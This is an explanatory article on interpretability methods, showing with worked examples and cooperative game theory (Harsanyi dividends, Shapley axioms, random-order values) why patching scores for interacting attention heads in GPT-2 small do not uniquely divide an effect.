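# Why interacting network components have no unique individual contributions

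## What does it mean to divide an effect among network components?

A neural network turns an input into an output through many smaller computations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by their internal parts, often score each part by how much it contributed to a particular output. To get these scores, they change one part, leave the others alone, and record how much the output changes. The scores add up to the whole effect and are easy to interpret if the parts act independently. But if one part's effect depends on the state of another, the scores need not add up, and several different sets of scores are compatible with the same experiments.

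A component is any part of a network that researchers can intervene on separately. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Their usual components are attention heads, which carry information from one word position to another, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position by itself. Researchers can choose larger or smaller components. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) allow anything from a whole attention block down to a single parameter, and split one image classifier into 82,944 components. Each layer of a transformer reads from a running vector of numbers, called the residual stream in the Transformer Circuits Thread, and adds its output to that vector. Information can therefore bypass any one component, and later layers work on the sum of many components' outputs.

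### The task and the measurement

Much of the evidence about interacting components comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI), in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They generated the prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The two names can open the sentence in either order, and researchers call the two patterns ABBA and BABA. Across 100,000 prompts, the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. The comparison set, pABC, uses three unrelated names ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to"), which keeps the grammar but removes the repetition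 that the task depends on. They traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes, including Duplicate Token Heads, which mark a name as having occurred before; S-Inhibition Heads, which direct attention away from that name; and Name Mover Heads, which copy the remaining name to the output. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports that IOI is still the most common benchmark for methods that locate important components.

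Researchers usually measure the logit difference on this task. A logit is the raw score a language model assigns to a possible next word, and the logit difference is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on IOI. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure for two reasons. Equal increases to both names' logits cancel out, and the measure is close to a linear function of the residual stream, so what a component writes there changes the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. Probabilities lack this second property. By their account, a component that adds 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the probability the other components have already produced. Two heads whose effects on the logits simply add would therefore appear to interact if a researcher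 measured them in probabilities, so whether components interact depends on the scale used.

To score a component, researchers run the model on the original prompt (the clean run) and on an altered prompt that lacks the information the task needs (the corrupted run). They store the activations, which are the numbers each component outputs. They then repeat one of the runs but replace the chosen component's activation, usually with its stored activation from the other run. The later layers compute from the new value, and the resulting change in the logit difference is the component's score. This method is called patching, and it can be done in two directions. In denoising, researchers start from the corrupted run and make one component clean, and the gain is the restore-one effect. In noising, they start from the clean run and corrupt one component, and the loss is the remove-one effect. Heimersheim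 and Nanda interpret denoising as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether the component is necessary for it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that noising is the current default for measuring importance in transformers.

Both effects are differences between entries in a larger table. For any set S of components, let v(S) be the output when the components in S keep their clean activations and all the others are replaced. The fully corrupted output is v(none), the clean output is v(all), and the total effect to be divided is v(all) − v(none). The restore-one effect of a component A is v(A) − v(none), and its remove-one effect is v(all) − v(all except A). With n components, the table has 2ⁿ entries. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) measures all 1,024 subsets of ten IOI heads,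 which is manageable, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Patching one component at a time in a single direction measures only n + 1 entries.

The value v(S) depends on what the researcher puts in place of the missing activations, because an overwritten component still sends numbers to the rest of the network. Shah and colleagues put this as "ablation is not removal". The value also depends on whether components in later layers can respond to a patch. In the usual denoising experiment they recompute from the altered residual stream, but under a strict reading of v(A) they would stay at their corrupted values. The example below assumes two heads in the same layer, so neither reads the other's output and this second complication does not arise between them.

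### Why researchers want one number per component

Giving each component one number makes the components easy to rank, and many researchers use such rankings to look for circuits, the subsets of components that carry out a task. One track of *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests how well a method finds the most important subset. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies attribution scores to that track, including on Llama 3.1 models. The test measures how closely circuits of increasing size reproduce the full model's behaviour.

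Scores also guide changes to models. Shah and colleagues used theirs to choose which components to switch off in five editing tasks, such as correcting individual errors, making a classifier "forget" a class, and locating a planted backdoor. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used interpretability methods to identify the heads of a Qwen3 model that matter most for retrieving facts from long texts. They kept full attention for those heads and gave the others a form that needs less computation, so a head wrongly ranked low permanently loses full attention.

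These uses rely, to different degrees, on additive credit assignment, which gives each component one number, with the numbers meant to sum to the total effect. If they sum to it exactly, the assignment is complete, a property game theorists call efficiency. (Wang and colleagues use "completeness" to mean that a circuit includes every component the model uses for the task.) Completeness permits statements such as "this head accounts for two thirds of the effect". Some methods are designed to have this property. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) scores the three inputs of an attention head (queries, keys and values), and the scores add up to the difference between the head's importance with all inputs clean and with all of them corrupted. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) lists efficiency among the axioms for its scores of individual neural units.

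Additive scores can be useful without completeness. Shah and colleagues switch off random subsets of 5 or 10 percent of a network's components and fit a linear model that predicts the output as a constant plus the scores of the components left on. They acknowledge that it is unclear in advance why a linear model should work for a network full of interactions, but theirs predicted the effects of ablating subsets not used in the fit. This is good evidence that additive scores can predict the effects of a certain kind of intervention. The claim that each score is the component's share of the output is stronger, and it is problematic.

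### Two heads, three sums

Suppose that two heads, A and B, write much the same information into the residual stream, and that a later component makes use of it only up to a ceiling. With both heads corrupted the logit difference is 0. With only A clean it is 3, with only B clean it is 2, and with both clean it is still 3:

v(none) = 0, v(A) = 3, v(B) = 2, v(A and B) = 3.

The restore-one effects are 3 for A and 2 for B, which sum to 5, more than the total effect of 3. The remove-one effects are 3 − 2 = 1 for A and 3 − 3 = 0 for B, which sum to 1, less than the total. Head B accounts for two thirds of the total effect in the first experiment and none of it in the second. Both sets of scores are correct results of their respective experiments.

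Two other pairs have the same total as this one. In an additive pair, each head contributes a fixed amount regardless of what the other does. In an AND pair, the later component needs both signals, so neither head has any effect alone.

| Pair | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(A and B) | Restore-one effects | Remove-one effects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 |
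| Additive | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 |

Only in the additive pair do all three sums agree. The size of the disagreement elsewhere follows from a single quantity, the interaction, which is the part of the joint effect left over after subtracting the separate effects:

interaction = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none).

The interaction is −2 for the overlapping pair, 0 for the additive pair and 3 for the AND pair. For two components, the restore-one effects always sum to the total effect minus the interaction, because restoring one component at a time leaves the interaction out. The remove-one effects always sum to the total effect plus the interaction, because removing one component at a time counts the interaction once for each component.

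Heimersheim and Nanda describe how this can cause a search to miss important components. In an AND circuit, denoising A or B alone has no effect, so a researcher who only denoises will miss both. Noising one component at a time misses both in an OR circuit, where either is enough. They expect the AND pattern where a later head depends on an earlier one, and the OR pattern where one head can stand in for another. Wang and colleagues found an early example of the OR pattern in IOI. When they knocked out all the Name Mover Heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

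Running both experiments and reporting both numbers is sound practice, but it does not divide the 3 points between the components. Scores of 3 and 0, 1 and 2, or 2 and 1 would all satisfy completeness for the overlapping pair. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, gives 2 and 1.

### An older form of the puzzle

Geneticists have argued over the same problem. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), Lewontin objected to dividing human traits between genes and environment. If causes interact in producing an event, he wrote, "it becomes conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes" of that event. If two men build a wall by both laying bricks, for example, counting each man's bricks is a fair measure of their contributions. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks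 doesn't show how much of the wall each man built. He thought it even more absurd to ask how much of a plant's height is due to fertiliser and how much to water.

The standard way around the problem was to ask instead how much of the variation across a population goes with differences in genes and how much with differences in environment. Lewontin replied that the answer depends on which genes and environments are common in that population, so it describes the population, not how the causes work. He made an exception for additive effects, where a change of environment makes the same difference to every genotype, so the mix of genes and environments no longer matters. The second row of the table above shows this case.

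Many readers know the argument as the question of how much of a rectangle's area is due to its length and how much to its width. That version is not in Lewontin's article. Tredoux (2019), in *The Nature and Nurture of Rectangles*, traces it to a 1958 textbook by the psychologist Donald Hebb, who asked about the width of a field. Tredoux, who defends the study of heritability, thinks the analogy is confused. He argues that both sides of a rectangle are essential but need not be equally important, and that in a rectangle of 3 by 4 the longer side contributes more because 4/12 is greater than 3/12. This is coherent as a ranking, but the two fractions sum to 7/12, so they do not divide the area. He also points out that logarithms turn the product into a sum, but the shares then depend on the unit of length. The longer side has 56% of the logarithm of the area if the sides are in metres and 51%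 if they are in centimetres.

A better reply is that although nobody can apportion the area of one rectangle, a group of rectangles can differ in area mainly because their lengths differ. Macmillan's textbook figure *A geometric analogy to heritability* illustrates both points. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006) reports that the first is widely accepted and allows that one factor may well account for more of the variation in a population. Patching also measures a difference, between a clean and a corrupted run, so this reply might seem to justify the scores.

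A gain in a rectangle's area can be attributed entirely to its length or its width only when one of them changes at a time. Suppose a field's length grows from 2 to 4 and its width from 3 to 5, so its area rises from 6 to 20, a gain of 14. Lengthening it alone would have added 6, and widening it alone would have added 4. The remaining 4 is the square in the new corner, which exists only because the field grew in both directions. Starting from the enlarged field instead, undoing the extra length removes 10 and undoing the extra width removes 8, and the sum of 18 counts the corner twice. Once the areas for all four combinations of length and width are known, no further measurement can settle whether the corner belongs to the length or to the width. A corrupted prompt similarly tends to change many heads at once.

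## Why do the measurements not fix a single division?

A complete table of v determines how large each interaction is and which components take part in it, but not how much of the interaction to credit to each component. Researchers in cooperative game theory, which studies how members of a group can divide what they earn together, established both facts long before anyone patched a network. The players in their games correspond to components, coalitions correspond to sets of clean components, and the amount each coalition can earn corresponds to v.

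### Splitting v into dividends

Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, credits the central idea to a 1959 paper by the economist John Harsanyi, who broke a coalition's earnings into pieces, one for each group of players inside it. The Harsanyi dividend of a set S is what remains of the set's effect after subtracting the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it:

d(S) = v(S) − v(none) − Σ d(T), summing over every non-empty T inside S except S itself.

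A single component has no smaller sets inside it, so its dividend is its restore-one effect. The dividend of a pair is the interaction between the two. Working through the recursion gives a direct formula, which mathematicians call inclusion–exclusion:

d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summing over every subset T of S, including none and S itself.

Here |S| is the number of components in S. An entry counts with a plus sign if T lacks an even number of the components in S, and with a minus sign if it lacks an odd number. For three components,

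d(ABC) = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(none).

The recursion fixes every dividend. Each single component's dividend follows from two entries of v, each pair's dividend then has only one possible value, and so on up to the full set. Conversely, all the dividends inside a set S add up to its effect, v(S) − v(none). Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that no other measure has this property, and describe the dividend as the contribution of a set that no subgroup can account for.

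For the two overlapping heads, the dividends are 3 for A, 2 for B and −2 for the pair, which sum to the total effect of 3. The −2 corrects for the overlap. Given the prompts and replacement activations that define v, it is as much a fact about the model as the other two dividends.

With more components, the signs of the dividends can alternate. Take three backup heads, any one of which is enough to raise the logit difference from 0 to 3. Each head has a dividend of 3, each of the three pairs has −3, and the trio has +3. The sum is 9 − 9 + 3 = 3. The trio's positive dividend corrects for the pairs having subtracted too much. It doesn't mean that the three heads cooperate in some way that the pairs do not, so it is a mistake to read each dividend's sign as a separate mechanism.

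### Sharing a dividend among its members

A component's own dividend plainly belongs to it. Each joint dividend still has to go to somebody if the scores are to sum to the total. A sharing system is a rule for this. For every set T, it specifies a share for each member, with no share negative and the shares in each set summing to 1, and it gives nothing to components outside T. The score of component i is then

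score(i) = Σ share of i in T × d(T), summing over every T that contains i.

All such scores are complete, because each dividend is fully distributed and the dividends sum to the total effect. The Harsanyi set contains every list of scores that some sharing system produces. *The Harsanyi Set for Cooperative TU-Games* (Vasil'ev and van der Laan, 2001) describes it as the results of all possible distributions of the dividends among the members.

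For two heads, the only choice is how to divide their joint dividend. If A's share is s and B's is 1 − s, then in the overlapping pair A scores 3 − 2s and B scores 2 − 2(1 − s) = 2s. The table shows the scores for the three pairs from the earlier example at three values of s, with A's score first.

| Pair | Dividends of A, B and the pair | s = 0 | s = 1/2 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 3, 2, −2 | 3 and 0 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
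| Additive | 2, 1, 0 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| AND | 0, 0, 3 | 0 and 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 and 0 |

The two heads' shares sum to 3 in every cell. In the overlapping pair, A's share ranges from one third of the total to all of it, so the rules disagree about which head contributes more. In the AND pair, a head's share can range from none of the total to all of it. The rules all agree on the additive pair because it has no joint dividend to divide. Testing a scoring method on a toy network with purely additive contributions therefore can't show whether the method divides interactions sensibly.

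*Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2023) defines the value v of a group of artists as the fees from subscribers who listened to nobody outside the group. The dividend of a set of artists is then the fees from subscribers who played exactly those artists. The paper proves that if every group of artists must receive at least its own value, each subscriber's fee must go to the artists that subscriber played, but it can be divided among them in any proportions. One rule in use, the user-centric rule, divides each fee in proportion to listening time. Since v depends only on which artists each subscriber played, and not for how long, the platform needs information from outside v to choose the division.

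The same set can also be described by its corners. A selector picks one member of each set of components and gives it that set's entire dividend. In *On Decomposition of Solutions for Coalitional Games*, Kroupa (2019) defines the selectope as the convex hull of the resulting score lists, meaning the lists and all their weighted averages. For the overlapping heads, the two selectors give (3, 0) and (1, 2), and the selectope is the line segment between them. Dehez reports that Vasil'ev studied the set in Russian papers of 1975 and 1978, and that Hammer, Peled and Sorensen arrived at it separately in 1977 and named it the selectope.

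Corners give the range of a single score. A component's score is lowest when it bears all of its negative joint dividends and gets none of the positive ones, and highest in the opposite case. For one of the three backup heads, the range is from 3 − 3 − 3 = −3 to 3 + 3 = 6, although the total effect is 3 and cleaning that head never lowers the output. Few researchers would defend a score of 6 or −3 here, so some further restriction is reasonable. One candidate requires that no component score below zero if v never falls when more components become clean. Dehez shows that this requirement reduces the Harsanyi set to the scores that come from averaging over orders of restoration. For the backup heads, it still allows any three non-negative scores that sum to 3, so one head can have all the credit or none.

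### How much a list of scores leaves out

Even if everyone agreed on a rule, the scores would contain much less information than v. With v(none) set to zero, v has 2ⁿ − 1 free numbers, one for each non-empty set, while a list of scores has n. For example, the Shapley value, which shares every dividend equally, is a linear function of v. It can produce any list of n numbers, since an additive v with those single effects has exactly those scores. By the standard dimension formula for linear maps, the value functions that share one list of Shapley scores differ along 2ⁿ − 1 − n independent directions, which is 1 direction for two components and 4 for three. Aghilar and colleagues' table of ten IOI heads holds 1,023 effects, so ten scores would leave 1,013 dimensions of it undetermined.

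We can construct these directions by removing a joint dividend and adding an equal share of it to each member's single dividend, which leaves the Shapley scores unchanged. There is one such move for each set of two or more components, or 2ⁿ − 1 − n moves for n components. For the overlapping heads, the move removes the joint dividend of −2 and lowers the single dividends from 3 and 2 to 2 and 1, which gives the additive pair. Both pairs have Shapley scores of 2 and 1, but corrupting B alone leaves the model's performance unchanged in the first pair and lowers it by 1 point in the second.

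Game theorists call the general task the inverse problem. *Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value* gives the criterion that two games have the same Shapley value exactly when the Shapley value of their difference is zero for every player. Faigle and Grabisch (2015), in *Bases and Linear Transforms of Cooperation Systems*, solve the inverse problem for every linear rule. They also let v(none) vary, which adds one dimension to the count. Any linear rule that outputs n numbers discards at least as many dimensions as the Shapley value does, so switching to another would not help. The loss is harmless if v is close to additive, because the discarded dimensions then contain little, and serious if it is not.

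The counting argument concerns what someone can infer about v from the scores. Choosing a sharing system is a separate problem, because even a researcher who has all 1,023 effects still has to choose which scores to compute from v.

### Shapley's axioms

The best-known answer to that second problem is to lay down conditions that any fair division should meet and show that only one division meets them. Lloyd Shapley did this in 1953. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for scoring a model's inputs, lists the conditions in their usual modern form. For components they are:

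- Completeness (efficiency): the scores sum to the total effect.
- Symmetry: if two components make the same difference to every set that contains neither, they get the same score.
- Null player: a component that never changes v gets zero.
- Additivity: the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the scores for each.

Shapley's theorem states that exactly one rule satisfies all four for every v. The proof is short once v is in terms of dividends. Consider a value function that equals some number d when every member of a set T is clean and zero otherwise, like the AND pair. Components outside T never change it, so they get zero. The members are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal scores, and by completeness those scores sum to d. Each member therefore gets d/|T|. Any v is a sum of such pieces, one for each dividend, so additivity fixes the rest:

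Shapley value of i = Σ d(T)/|T|, summing over every T that contains i.

For the overlapping heads the pieces contribute (3, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1), which sum to (2, 1).

Without symmetry, the argument doesn't determine how much each member of T receives. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) proves that every sharing system satisfies the other three axioms. Dehez presents a matching theorem by Vasil'ev that completeness, null player, additivity and the condition that nobody scores below zero when no dividend is negative yield the entire Harsanyi set. Adding symmetry reduces that set to a single point.

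Machine learning researchers have sometimes overlooked the need for a symmetry axiom. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) rebuts a claim that symmetry was redundant in one version of the axioms. Its counterexample uses a model that multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1. Scores of 0, 0 and 1 satisfy the conditions that were supposed to be sufficient, but the Shapley value gives each input a third. The model has one joint dividend, and the 0, 0, 1 division is a selector because it gives that whole dividend to one input.

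Splitting the overlap equally requires additivity as well as symmetry. A restores 3 points and B restores 2, so the heads are not interchangeable and the symmetry axiom does not apply to them directly. It applies only to the −2, which additivity allows a researcher to separate and score on its own. A rule without additivity could divide the total in proportion to the restore-one effects, giving A 1.8 and B 1.2. These scores sum to the total, and the rule treats interchangeable heads alike, in effect assigning 60% of the overlap to A. Whether this division is worse than 2 and 1 depends on how important additivity is.

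### What the axioms have in their favour

Additivity is very useful in patching experiments. Researchers usually average over many prompts, and with an additive rule the scores for the average are the average of the scores. Likewise, a head's score for the logit difference equals its score for the correct name's logit minus its score for the wrong name's. The proportional rule has neither property. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) is mostly critical but acknowledges that dropping additivity can leave scores meaningless. For example, dividing the total equally among all components that do anything satisfies the other three axioms, but it gives the additive pair 1.5 each when their effects are 2 and 1. However, any sharing system with fixed shares is additive, so these advantages favour a fixed rule over one that varies with v, but not equal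 shares in particular.

The case for equal shares is an argument from indifference. In the AND pair, swapping A and B leaves v unchanged, so a rule that scores them differently must use something other than the measurements. If a researcher has no other information, equal shares are a sound default convention, but that lack of information does not show that the two heads contributed equally.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) proves that the axioms single out the Shapley value of a given game even if they apply only to that game's subgames and to the sums and differences of these. This largely answers the objection that the theorem requires the rule to behave well on every possible v, while a researcher has only one. In patching, a subgame is the experiment in which certain heads stay corrupted throughout. For the overlapping heads, subtracting the experiment where only A can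 be clean and the one where only B can be clean from the full experiment leaves a value function that is −2 when both are clean and zero otherwise. All the values needed for this come from one table of measurements. The researcher must still accept that a difference between experiments should have its own scores, and that those scores should obey symmetry.

*Circuit Fingerprints* shows how the axioms enter a recent method. An attention head uses its queries and keys to decide which positions to read and its values to decide what to copy from them, so the three inputs interact by design. The method runs each head with all eight combinations of clean and corrupted inputs and measures how well the output aligns with the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. It then computes a Shapley value for each input, which for the query is

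score(Q) = d(Q) + d(QK)/2 + d(QV)/2 + d(QKV)/3.

The stated reason is to avoid choosing the weights arbitrarily. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, the scores of Name Mover Heads come mainly from the query and those of S-Inhibition Heads mainly from the key. Heads with similar roles cluster together.

The clusters are good evidence that the eight measurements contain information about what a head does. They are weaker evidence for equal shares, because any other fixed sharing rule also gives weighted sums of the same eight measurements and might separate the heads just as well. Labels such as "query-dominated" can depend on the sharing rule. For example, a simplified head's alignment might be the product of a query number and a key number. Both are 1 when corrupted, and when clean the query is 3 and the key is 2. The total effect is 6 − 1 = 5, and the dividends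 are 2 for the query, 1 for the key and 2 for the pair. Equal sharing gives the query 3 and the key 2. If the key receives the pair's whole dividend, the query has 2 and the key has 3, so the label changes from "query-dominated" to "key-dominated".

Two components keep the same ranking under every sharing system only if their single dividends differ by more than the size of their joint dividend. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, the choice of sharing system also affects how much credit other heads receive. The method passes a head's importance back to earlier components according to which of its inputs they supply, so moving a joint dividend from the query to the key moves credit from the heads that shape the query to those that shape the key.

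### Whether the axioms settle anything about a model

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, argue that the axioms have been used to justify too much. Computing attribution scores requires choosing a value function, v, and a way of aggregating it into one number per component. The axioms constrain only the aggregation, so the Shapley value can divide v fairly even if v measures the wrong thing.

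Their example is a model with two inputs, f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where the inputs come from a bell-shaped distribution with correlation ρ. A common value function handles a missing input by averaging the model's output over the values that input tends to take given the other one. Suppose ρ = 0.5, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, so f = 5. The Shapley scores are then 3.75 and 0.75, which sum to 4.5 because the model's average output of 0.5 is counted separately. With a value function that corrects for the correlation, the scores are x₁ + x₁x₂/2 = 3 and x₂ + x₁x₂/2 = 2. Both pairs of scores satisfy all four axioms. For network components, the corresponding choice is what to put in place of the missing activations.

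The same distinction helps with a dispute over whether Shapley scores track relevance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) constructs classifiers in which a feature of "paramount importance" for a prediction scores zero, while a feature that plays no part in explaining that prediction has the largest score in absolute terms. Neither result breaks an axiom. The null player axiom gives zero to a component that never changes v, but a component that does change v can also score zero if its positive and negative effects cancel. If v(A) = 1, v(B) = 2 and v(A and B) = 1, head A raises the output by 1 when it is restored alone and lowers it by 1 when B is already restored, so its Shapley value is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. A feature with a non-zero score must change v somewhere, even if it is irrelevant by the separate, logical definition of relevance that the *Refutation* uses. The examples are a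 strong reason not to read a zero as "unimportant". They show a mismatch between v and the researcher's question, which no aggregation rule could repair.

Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude that completeness is the only property an attribution needs, and that the choice of aggregation matters less than the choice of v. This goes too far, because even scores of 100 and −97 satisfy completeness for the overlapping heads. Completeness would also allow a positive score for a head that does nothing, so at least the null player axiom should be kept.

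Aggregation also matters when interactions are large, as another of their examples shows. A model adds two uncorrelated inputs and ignores a third, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the first. The Shapley value assigns 16% of the output variance to the ignored input and 34% to the first, while a proportional rule applied to the same value function assigns them 0% and 50%. Even the corrected scores in the product example depend on a convention. The better value function isolates the term x₁x₂, but the equal split of that term comes from the Shapley value.

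A more basic objection is that completeness may be the wrong requirement. *Feature Importance* (2023), a critique of Shapley values in statistics, asks why anyone would expect importance to be additive in a model with interactions, and why the axioms should refer to every possible submodel. The second objection is fairly strong for patching, because most entries of v describe mixtures of clean and corrupted activations that never occur in ordinary use, and whether two heads count as symmetric can depend on those mixtures. The critique also asks, "What does a Shapley value of 7.2 mean?" Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. A score of 7.2 therefore means that cleaning the head raises the logit difference by 7.2 on average over such coalitions. This is a clear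 measure of the average effect of an intervention, but it doesn't show which head an interaction belongs to.

Symmetry raises a further difficulty in networks because researchers choose the boundaries of components, whereas the players in an economic game are people or firms. In the AND pair, heads A and B get 1.5 each. If another researcher treats A as two halves, both of which the later component needs, the dividend of 3 is split among three components and each gets 1. A's halves then have 2 together and B has 1, although the model and its behaviour are the same. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* describes a related effect in a method that applies the Shapley value layer by layer. If a network computes x₁x₂ first and then multiplies by x₃, splitting equally at each step gives x₁ and x₂ a quarter each and x₃ a half, whereas the direct calculation gives each input a third.

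Shapley considered unequal treatment in his original 1953 paper. In the weighted version of his value, each player has a weight, and the members of a set share its dividend in proportion to their weights. A weight of 2 for the undivided head A and 1 for B gives scores of 2 and 1, which match the scores after the split. But the choice of weights needs a justification. Dehez applies the method to accidents in which several people add to the damage in turn, and a court can base the weights on each person's negligence. Researchers could weight heads by their number of parameters or the size of their outputs, but they would need to argue that these quantities measure how much credit a head deserves. Raising a head's weight can also lower its score. In the overlapping pair, a larger weight for A gives it a larger share of the −2.

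## How does the order of removal or restoration change the scores?

Restoring each component on its own can give scores that miss the total effect. Researchers can guarantee the right total by restoring components cumulatively. They start from the corrupted run, make one component clean, keep it clean while they restore the next, and continue until every component is clean. Each component's score is its marginal contribution, the change in v when it joins the components already restored. In the order A, B, C, the scores are

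v(A) − v(none), v(AB) − v(A) and v(ABC) − v(AB).

The sum telescopes, meaning that v(A) and v(AB) cancel and leave v(ABC) − v(none), the total effect. The cancellation works for any order and any number of components, so every order produces complete scores. Removing components cumulatively from the clean run gives the same scores as restoring them in the reverse order, because both procedures pass through the same intermediate runs.

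Different orders can divide the same total differently. In the overlapping pair, where v(A) = 3, v(B) = 2 and v(A and B) = 3, restoring A first gives A 3 and B 0, while restoring B first gives B 2 and A 1. Each order assigns the whole overlap of −2 to the head restored second. In an AND pair, the head restored second gets the whole score, because the first has no effect alone. A restore-one experiment measures every component as if it came first, and a remove-one experiment measures every component as if it came last. No single order can put every component first or every component last, so the scores from these experiments need not sum to the total.

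### Averaging over orders

A researcher with no reason to prefer one order can average over several. A random-order value gives each order π a probability p(π) and scores a component by its expected marginal contribution:

score(i) = Σ p(π) × [v(i and all components before it in π) − v(all components before i in π)], summing over every order π.

An average of complete scores is also complete. The Weber set contains the scores from every possible choice of p. Kroupa defines it equivalently as the convex hull of the score lists from single orders. For the overlapping heads, the Weber set is the same line segment as the selectope. Making all orders equally likely gives the Shapley values for any number of components, and for the overlapping heads these values are the midpoint of the segment.

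Il Idrissi and colleagues state that only the uniform distribution over orders produces the Shapley values. This is true for two or three components but not for four. Suppose we start with the uniform distribution, slightly raise the probabilities of the orders ABCD and BADC, and lower those of ABDC and BACD by the same amount. Component A comes first in one raised order and one lowered order, and it joins B in the other raised order and the other lowered order, so the changes cancel and its score stays the same. The changes also cancel for B, C and D.

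The uniform distribution has maximum entropy, meaning that it assumes as little as possible about the order, which is a reasonable argument for using it as a default. But the components of a network do not join a run in an unknown order that a researcher might estimate. The uniform distribution describes a set of experiments, so its average is informative only if those experiments are the ones of interest.

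Every random-order value is also a way of sharing Harsanyi dividends. In a given order, a set's dividend is added to v when the last of its members becomes clean, so that member receives all of it. A component's share of the dividend, averaged over orders, is the probability that it comes last among the set's members. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025), which attributes the width of prediction intervals to a model's inputs, gives this conversion and notes that the Weber set is therefore a subset of the Harsanyi set.

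The two sets coincide for two components, but with three or more, some sharing systems match no distribution over orders. For example, one of the three backup heads could score 6 under dividend sharing if it received the trio's whole dividend and none of the negative dividends of the two pairs that include it. To give the same score, an order would have to place that head last among the three but not last in either pair, which is impossible.

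Averaging over every order is feasible only for small numbers of components. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have more than 10²⁴⁹ orders, but each order needs only 145 entries of v, so researchers can average over a sample of orders instead. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* proves that uniformly sampled orders give unbiased estimates of the Shapley values, and shows how to reweight the same sample to estimate the scores for another distribution of orders without new runs. In a test with 16 inputs, sampling 1,000 orders was about ten times faster than the exact calculation. A sample also shows how much each component's score varies between orders.

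### Three components and a reversed ranking

Consider three heads with v(none) = 0 and these values:

v(A) = 3, v(B) = 1, v(C) = 3, v(AB) = 4, v(AC) = 3, v(BC) = 5, v(ABC) = 5.

The total effect is 5. Heads A and C duplicate each other, so restoring both gives no more than restoring either. Head B adds 1 by itself and another 1 if C is also restored. The dividend is −3 for the pair AC, +1 for BC, and 0 for both AB and the trio.

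| Method | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore-one effects | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Remove-one effects | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Order A, B, C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Order A, C, B | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Order B, A, C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Order B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Order C, A, B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Order C, B, A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Average of the six orders (Shapley values) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |

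Head A ties for the highest restore-one effect but has the lowest remove-one effect. Head B has the lowest restore-one effect and the highest remove-one effect. A and B have equal Shapley values. Running both patching experiments would therefore not settle whether A or B matters more, even with perfectly accurate measurements.

Such a reversal cannot happen with only two components. The difference between their restore-one effects is v(A) − v(B). The difference between their remove-one effects is

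[v(A and B) − v(B)] − [v(A and B) − v(A)] = v(A) − v(B),

which is the same number. In both experiments, comparing A with B amounts to comparing the run where only A is clean with the run where only B is clean. A third component makes these comparisons differ. Restore-one effects compare A with B while C is corrupted, and the difference is 3 − 1 = 2. Remove-one effects compare them while C is clean, and the difference is v(AC) − v(BC) = −2. The Shapley values average these two differences, which gives the tie.

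The guarantee for two components applies only to signed scores. If v(A) = 3, v(B) = 2 and the heads cancel so that v(A and B) = 0, the remove-one effects are −2 for A and −3 for B. A still ranks above B because −2 is greater than −3, but a researcher who ranks by absolute size would put B first. The guarantee also doesn't cover cumulative restoration, where the ranking of A and B in the overlapping pair depends on which is restored first.

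### Orders that carry meaning

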